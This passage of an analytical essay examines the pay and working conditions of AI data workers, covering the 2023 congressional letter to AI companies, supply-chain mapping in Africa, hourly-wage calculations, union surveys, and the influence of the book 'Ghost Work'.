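On September 13, 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and six colleagues wrote to the heads of nine companies. According to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023), they timed the letter to come just before AI chief executives appeared at a special briefing in Congress. The letter (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023) uses the term "ghost work" in its first sentence and cites Gray and Suri's book in its first footnote. The first recipient listed is Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, Gray's employer. The others headed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM.

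Two more footnotes cite the book, one for the statement that millions of people do this work and one for their lack of benefits. The book only weakly supports the first, since its estimates mostly count other kinds of gig workers. In their questions, however, the lawmakers switched to the term "data work", which they defined as preparing, cleaning and labeling data for AI training and reviewing AI outputs, "including in real time". The definition closely follows the Partnership's description of data enrichment, which lists the same activities and ends "sometimes performed in real time". Another footnote cites the white paper, so the lawmakers probably drew on it for their definition.

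The switch was sensible because a company asked about its ghost work could reply that it hides nobody, but it could less easily deny that people label its data. The lawmakers also defined "your company" to include contractors, subcontractors and platforms, and "data workers" to include anyone the company pays indirectly. If Uber had been a recipient, those definitions would have made it answer for Ayesha.

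The eight questions, most of them in several parts, covered:

- what each company told the public about its data workers
- how many it had used since 2020, in which countries and through which contractors
- how it ensured a living wage
- whether a suspended worker could appeal to a human
- what care it offered people who had to look at traumatizing material
- how poor working conditions could affect accuracy and bias
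- whether it logged workers' keystrokes or photographed them, and how it protected consumers' data
- how it protected workers' freedom to organize and bargain.

One question, on piecework, was whether the company ran "a task pilot to estimate task length", which the white paper recommends. Another was whether the company had an internal platform for data work. The book cited in the first footnote had already described Microsoft's platform, UHRS.

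The lawmakers wanted replies by October 11. Less than two weeks later, 24 worker and civil society groups wrote to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, that the companies had "failed to adequately answer". Their letter, which TechEquity Collaborative (2023) published, does not specify which companies had replied or what was missing. Computer Weekly contacted all nine companies for its article *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers*. Scale AI confirmed that it had sent a response but would not discuss it, Microsoft said it had nothing to share, and the other seven did not reply. Jayapal's office didn't say whether she was satisfied. The seven companies that did not reply to the magazine may still have replied to Congress, so it remains unclear how much the lawmakers learned.

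Only one of the groups' eight requests to Schumer, priority for data workers' health, safety and wages, was specifically about the people who make AI. The others covered issues such as warehouse surveillance, automated hiring and firing, and the right to organize. Their letter does not use the term "ghost work". Its only reference to ghosts is "jefe fantasma", or ghost boss, the name New York delivery workers use for the gig companies.

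Gray also shares credit for the congressional letter. In *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, Kauffman and Hanna welcomed the letter on behalf of two organizations whose research it cites. The letter's opening phrase came from *Ghost Work*, but the lawmakers took their evidence on unexplained nonpayment from Turkopticon and the press.

Binding rules have come from elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the book influenced them. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty to set binding labor standards for gig work. It covers platform workers whether or not they count as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so it could protect someone like Ayesha if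 India ratifies it. The European Union's due diligence directive, which addresses abuses in companies' supply chains, won't apply until July 2029. According to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, amendments in 2026 limited it to very large companies.

### Putting names on the map

Gray and Suri had to imagine the exchange between Uber and Ayesha. Later researchers have tried to trace actual chains, company by company. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union. Five of the eight authors are on the union's steering committee, and all five had worked for Sama or Majorel, another outsourcing firm. Their experience was useful because such firms change names and sometimes describe data work as "call centre services".

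The team identified 17 firms, ten of which had active operations in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The researchers conclude that the clients are mostly North American and European, but they had client information for only seven firms. The headcounts look wrong. The team lists Africashore with 3,047,956 employees, which would make it a bigger employer than Walmart, and Teleperformance Nigeria with 410,000, roughly the parent company's workforce worldwide. The map is more useful for showing where the firms operate, although an office in a country doesn't prove that anyone labels data there.

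The team also surveyed 81 current and former workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 68 who named an employer, 15 chose Facebook or its parent, Meta, and 11 of those also chose another company. Who employs these moderators is disputed, so the answers don't necessarily show confusion, and members of the union have taken Meta to court over conditions at its contractors. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about problems at work reported strict confidentiality agreements, which make it harder for outsiders to trace responsibility. But the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when clients demand it, which supports the Partnership's decision to focus on buyers.

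Pidoux and colleagues cite *Ghost Work* once, in a list of seven works that responded to data workers' situation. Their findings don't depend on it. They also want to get beyond the labels "invisible" and "underclass", a word in Gray and Suri's subtitle, because they think such language can undermine workers seeking recognition for their skills. Gray and Suri are predecessors, but the union members' own experience shaped the study far more.

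Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) announced a second map in October 2026. Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, linked 13 labeling companies to 141 corporate customers and 31 countries. She combined existing databases with her own list of the labeling companies' delivery centers, which she used to approximate the workers' locations. Ma calls her subject "AI colonialism", and the university's announcement mentions neither Gray nor the book, so the map is evidence only of a shared interest. Ma does share Gray's concern with workers' isolation. "People don't even know about their fellow co-workers," she said, and she hopes that workers can use a future version of the map to find one another.

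## Fair pay for labeling and the workers' campaigns

A company that accepts responsibility for the people who label its data still has to work out how much it pays them for their time. On a platform, it sets a price per task and may never learn how long a worker spends finding and completing the task.

### From a piece rate to an hourly wage

For *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, researchers hired annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid them $5 for every 40 samples. They estimated that a batch would take at most 30 minutes, which comes to at least $10 an hour, and checked that this exceeded the federal minimum wage where the annotators lived.

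Getting the job also took time. Candidates had a ten-minute interview, studied ten examples and then labeled ten test items. Suppose this took half an hour, finding the job took another half hour, and both were unpaid. The worker then completes four batches.

| What the calculation includes | Pay | Time | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling only | $20 | 2 hours | $10.00 |
| Interview and test as well | $20 | 2½ hours | $8.00 |
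| Searching as well | $20 | 3 hours | $6.67 |
| The same, with one batch rejected | $15 | 3 hours | $5.00 |

The client can truthfully report $10 an hour while the worker makes less than the US federal minimum of $7.25. The unpaid hour matters because microwork mostly consists of very short jobs. On a job of 40 batches, with none rejected, it would lower the wage only to $9.52.

Some clients correct part of the error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and paid its recommended $12 an hour, topping up the payment when a task took longer than estimated. The top-ups covered the extra time spent on slow tasks, but not the time people spent looking for tasks.

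In the book, Gray and Suri describe Joan, who lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and works on MTurk. After years of practice, she can earn about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. The federal minimum wage would have given her $72.50. Her earnings are hard to reconcile with Gray and Suri's claim that experienced workers can match the hourly wages of entry-level service jobs.

Their better argument is that such jobs also involve commutes and unpredictable shifts, which someone caring for a parent may not be able to manage. In 1,729 survey responses, money was the main motive for 46 to 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform. The other motives help explain why people accept low pay, but they don't make the pay fair, because the client gets the same labels whatever the worker's motive.

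### The two figures Congress heard

In a 2023 letter to AI companies, which Senator Markey's office published, lawmakers cited a median wage of $1.77 an hour on MTurk and wrote that up to a third of workers' time went unpaid. Both figures have a sound basis but need some qualification.

The first figure comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017). A browser plugin that workers chose to install recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people between September 2014 and January 2017, so the data were more than six years old when they reached Congress. The paper counts hours in three ways. Timing each task from acceptance to submission gave a median hourly wage of $1.77 per worker, but this counts some minutes twice, because people accept several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. Merging the overlaps gave $2.11,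 and adding gaps of up to a minute between tasks gave $1.99. The lawmakers quoted the lowest of the three estimates, and "about $2" would have been fairer.

The median also gives a person who tried one task the same weight as a person who did 100,000. Half the workers had logged about six hours or less. The few who did a lot of work tended to earn more, which partly supports Gray and Suri's view that workers earn more with experience. But only 4 percent of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage, and half of those had done 12 tasks or fewer, so experience can't fully explain higher pay.

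Requesters, meanwhile, paid $11.58 an hour on average. Both numbers can be right because the low-paying requesters posted far more work.

Most of the unpaid time that Hara and colleagues measured went into "returned" tasks, which workers accepted and then gave up. These took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours recorded, or nearly a third. That figure probably overstates the time workers actually spent on them. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than half a minute, but the average was over six minutes, so some people may have left a task open and forgotten it.

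The plugin recorded the outcome of fewer than a third of tasks. Rejected tasks accounted for only 0.7 percent of the time spent on those. Workers also give up tasks to avoid a rejection, because a rejection can shut them out of later jobs. The average also obscures the worst cases, such as the "mass rejections" Kauffman and Hanna describe, in which a requester turns down every submission, keeps the data and pays nobody.

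The lawmakers' other figure matches an estimate in Toxtli, Suri and Savage's *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021). The researchers followed 100 MTurk workers through 40,903 tasks and found that unpaid activities, such as searching and messaging requesters, took 33 percent of the workers' time each day. Counting that time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83.

That is a drop of a quarter, which is consistent with unpaid time equal to 33 percent of the *paid* time. Medians need not move in proportion, so this doesn't prove a mistake. But *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced data, cites a separate estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, or 23 percent of the total. A quarter therefore seems a safer figure than a third for the unpaid share of total working time. The Suri on this study is Gray's co-author, so if the lawmakers relied on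 it, they drew on the research partnership behind *Ghost Work* in a way that the book's footnotes don't show.

### Three standards of fair pay

The simplest standard for judging an hourly wage is the legal minimum. For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a collection of news articles in four languages, researchers based pay on Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. They paid 26 cents for comparing a pair of articles, so a worker who finished one pair every 14 minutes would earn about the minimum. They also paid 15 cents for some rejected work, if the worker's comments followed the instructions. Workers rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for things like pay and task design.

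The minimum wage is a practical standard for labeling pay because anyone can look it up, a government has set it, and a team with a small grant can afford it. In the United States, however, it does not cover independent contractors, so clients on most platforms can choose whether to use it as a benchmark. It can also be very low. Gray and Suri cite a 2018 estimate that a worker in Alabama needed $14.65 an hour to rent a two-bedroom home, about twice the minimum there.

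A local living wage is meant to close that gap. Paying above it is the first of five guidelines in the Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources*. The best argument for a local standard is that wages exist to support people, and $5 buys more in some places than in others. A company can therefore apply the same principle everywhere while paying different rates. But workers can live on an hourly living wage only if they get enough hours, and Kala seldom did.

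Williams and Miceli reject local rates altogether and argue that pay should reflect the nature of the work and the value it generates, wherever the worker lives. Contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, they write, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar tasks for the same client. The Kenyans' tasks included sorting material about child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Both groups' labels were equally useful to the client, and reading about torture is no less harmful to a worker in Kenya than to one in the United States. Pay based on value is hard to set in practice, because a model learns from so many labels that nobody can say how much revenue one of them produced.

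Clients raise a different objection, that higher pay would disrupt local economies. The most plausible version is that labeling at $15 an hour could draw nurses and teachers away from jobs that a city needs more. Williams and Miceli call the claim a myth and reply that current wages barely cover survival and leave workers unable to plan ahead or pay for their children's education.

Their reply shows that $2 is too little but doesn't show that $15 would be harmless. The objection's bigger weakness is that it applies only to very high wages, and a client could double or triple $2 without coming near them. Clients who make the argument also save money by it, so they should have to give some evidence for it.

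One way around the problem is to match the pay of a comparable local job. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find expert material, researchers set a base rate of $7 an hour to compete with the average pay of teaching assistants at the annotators' universities. At that rate, annotators would not have to give up a better use of their skills. The legal minimum and the living wage are both floors, so a company could pay a living wage for every hour, including those now unpaid, and still owe workers more in Williams and Miceli's view.

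### What research papers disclose

Outsiders can't apply any of these standards unless the client publishes what it paid. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,603 papers from leading conferences on language processing, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. The share of task descriptions that did not mention pay fell from 62.5 percent in 2018–2021 to 36.7 percent in 2022–2025, while the share that gave a specific amount rose from 18.1 to 31.8 percent.

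This is progress, though less than it first appears. More researchers now mention pay, but among tasks described as paid, the share with a specific amount rose only from 64 to 66 percent. An amount per task or a lump sum also counted as specific, so the share of tasks for which a reader could calculate an hourly wage must be lower. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers by searching for words related to annotation, which may favor papers that take annotation seriously.

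In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about these matters. But reporting in general had been improving before then and improved more slowly afterward, so the checklist may only have formalized a change already underway.

*Ghost Work* has no evident role in the argument for publishing pay rates either. *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, argues for publishing them so that readers can see the conditions of the labor. It cites a 2018 paper by Silberman and colleagues, and Six Silberman's work on Turkopticon predates *Ghost Work*.

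### A union counts the waiting time

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) gives newer figures for American workers. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers for the report and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour.

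An hourly rate can also work like a piece rate. A rater at Telus, an outsourcing company, said they had to check YouTube videos in an estimated five minutes each, and that the company still paid for five if a video took ten. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a rater whose videos took ten minutes each would earn $7 for an hour of work.

Independent contractors earned a median of $20.50 an hour, almost as much as the $21 for full-time employees and well above the $14.60 for part-time employees. But 56 percent of contractors received no pay for training, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. Contractors also lack the legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. Among all respondents, 31 percent had been suspended, usually without pay, and 25 percent relied on public assistance.

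The survey can't show how common any of this is. The union tested the questions on its own members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance and a connection to other workers were the most likely to see it and answer. The union was also campaigning at GlobalLogic, one of the most common employers in the sample. The contractors' median is based on 21 answers, and the report gives their share of the sample as 23 percent in one place and 19 percent in another. Such a sample can't support the report's claim that the poor conditions in the Global South are "also widespread" in the United States. And $15 is still several times what the Kenyan workers were paid.

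Gray's influence on the report is visible but small. It appears in the title and in one note, which cites *Ghost Work* as one of 17 works on data workers in the Global South and their conditions. The book is an odd fit for that list, since half its fieldwork was in the United States. The survey's findings do not draw on it.

### Raises, contracts and names

In 2023 Google's raters, who judge the quality of search results, won their first raise. According to the Communications Workers of America, some had earned as little as $10 an hour. Their pay rose to $14 immediately, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. Google already had a $15 minimum, but according to Verdict, a rater named Stackhouse said it "explicitly excluded" raters. In 2025 a search rater at Telus still earned $14, though the 2023 deal may not have covered that company.

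For someone working 29 hours a week, a raise from $10 to $14 an hour is worth about $6,000 a year. The union credits the workers' organizing and its own support, and its account does not connect the raise to *Ghost Work*. The raise fits the book's argument that workers gain by finding one another, but unions knew this long before the book. In 2024, Google Help workers at Accenture went further and bargained a contract that guarantees remote work and six weeks' severance and bans keystroke monitoring.

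Workers' organizations mostly avoid the word "ghost". Turkopticon's Krystal Kauffman has called MTurk's workers a "shadow workforce", but "data workers" is the standard term in the group's 2023 press release and in the letter to Senator Schumer that it signed and posted. The Data Workers' Inquiry also uses that term in its name. Moderators name their groups after their job, as in the African Content Moderators Union and the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which worked with the UNI Global Union federation on eight protocols for safe moderation. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the exception, though the job titles it gives for workers are rater, writer and trainer.

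This is probably because a job title helps in bargaining, where a union has to explain why its members' work takes skill. Academics have also tried other names. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite Gray and Suri but use the term "invisible collar" work, by analogy with blue- and white-collar jobs. They interviewed 52 requesters and found that many had naive ideas about who the workers were and what they could do.

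### Experts at the last mile

Labeling increasingly calls for specialists, such as biologists with doctorates, who do not readily bring to mind the "new global underclass" that Gray and Suri warn of in their subtitle. In the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, the share of tasks done by annotators with specialized knowledge rose from 19.2 percent in the earlier period to 37.2 percent in the later one, while the share done by crowdworkers fell from 46.7 to 25 percent. The number of crowdwork tasks still rose, from 358 to 476, so experts worked alongside crowdworkers rather than replacing them.

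Expertise does not guarantee high pay. The *MRMR* annotators worked on questions in their own academic fields for $7 an hour, or about $1.17 for a ten-minute question. For *GENDIS*, the researchers paid annotators, mostly graduates or students, consultants' rates that depended on both seniority and country. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did their own expert labeling, with a team that ranged from master's students to professors, mostly in Germany and Austria, and put the personnel cost at about €6,300. The hours they list seem to total about 160, so the rate would be roughly €39 an hour, including the employer's costs. None of these academic figures shows what an AI company pays a doctor or a mathematician in 2026.

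Conditions in the commercial market are closer to those in the book than the workers' qualifications might suggest. A worker with a doctorate told the union's researchers that a company had recruited biology experts but given them the same work as everyone else, except for one task. "No matter what we do, we're going to get paid the same," another said. On Outlier, a labeling platform, one worker had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

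So the insecurity that Gray and Suri described has reached people with advanced degrees. Their fieldwork had already included some well-educated workers, such as Kala, who has a degree in electrical engineering. "Underclass" suggests a group stuck at the bottom, so it is still the wrong word for many of these workers. More than half of the union's respondents had another job, and the median time with an employer was one year. The word better fits the quarter who were on public assistance.

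The last-mile paradox's prediction that new kinds of tasks would appear has held up well. Justin labeled couches, while workers today grade chatbots' answers and try to provoke harmful ones. In the sample of research papers, the number of tasks in which people evaluated a model's output rose from 380 to 1,043 between the two periods, though the number of papers also grew.

The paradox is less reassuring about how much work will be left. Kunilovskaya and colleagues labeled 41 papers by hand as a standard for testing AI models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with that standard 79.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than two human annotators agreed with each other. It then processed the other 1,603 papers for about €8,300, or around €5 each, compared with more than €150 for each paper labeled by hand. The project did need people, as Gray and Suri would have predicted, but for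 only 2.5 percent of the papers.

Even checking AI output is becoming partly automated. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said raters working on Google's AI were instructed to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of researching it themselves. Another worker on Google projects had rated how well AI systems rated AI.
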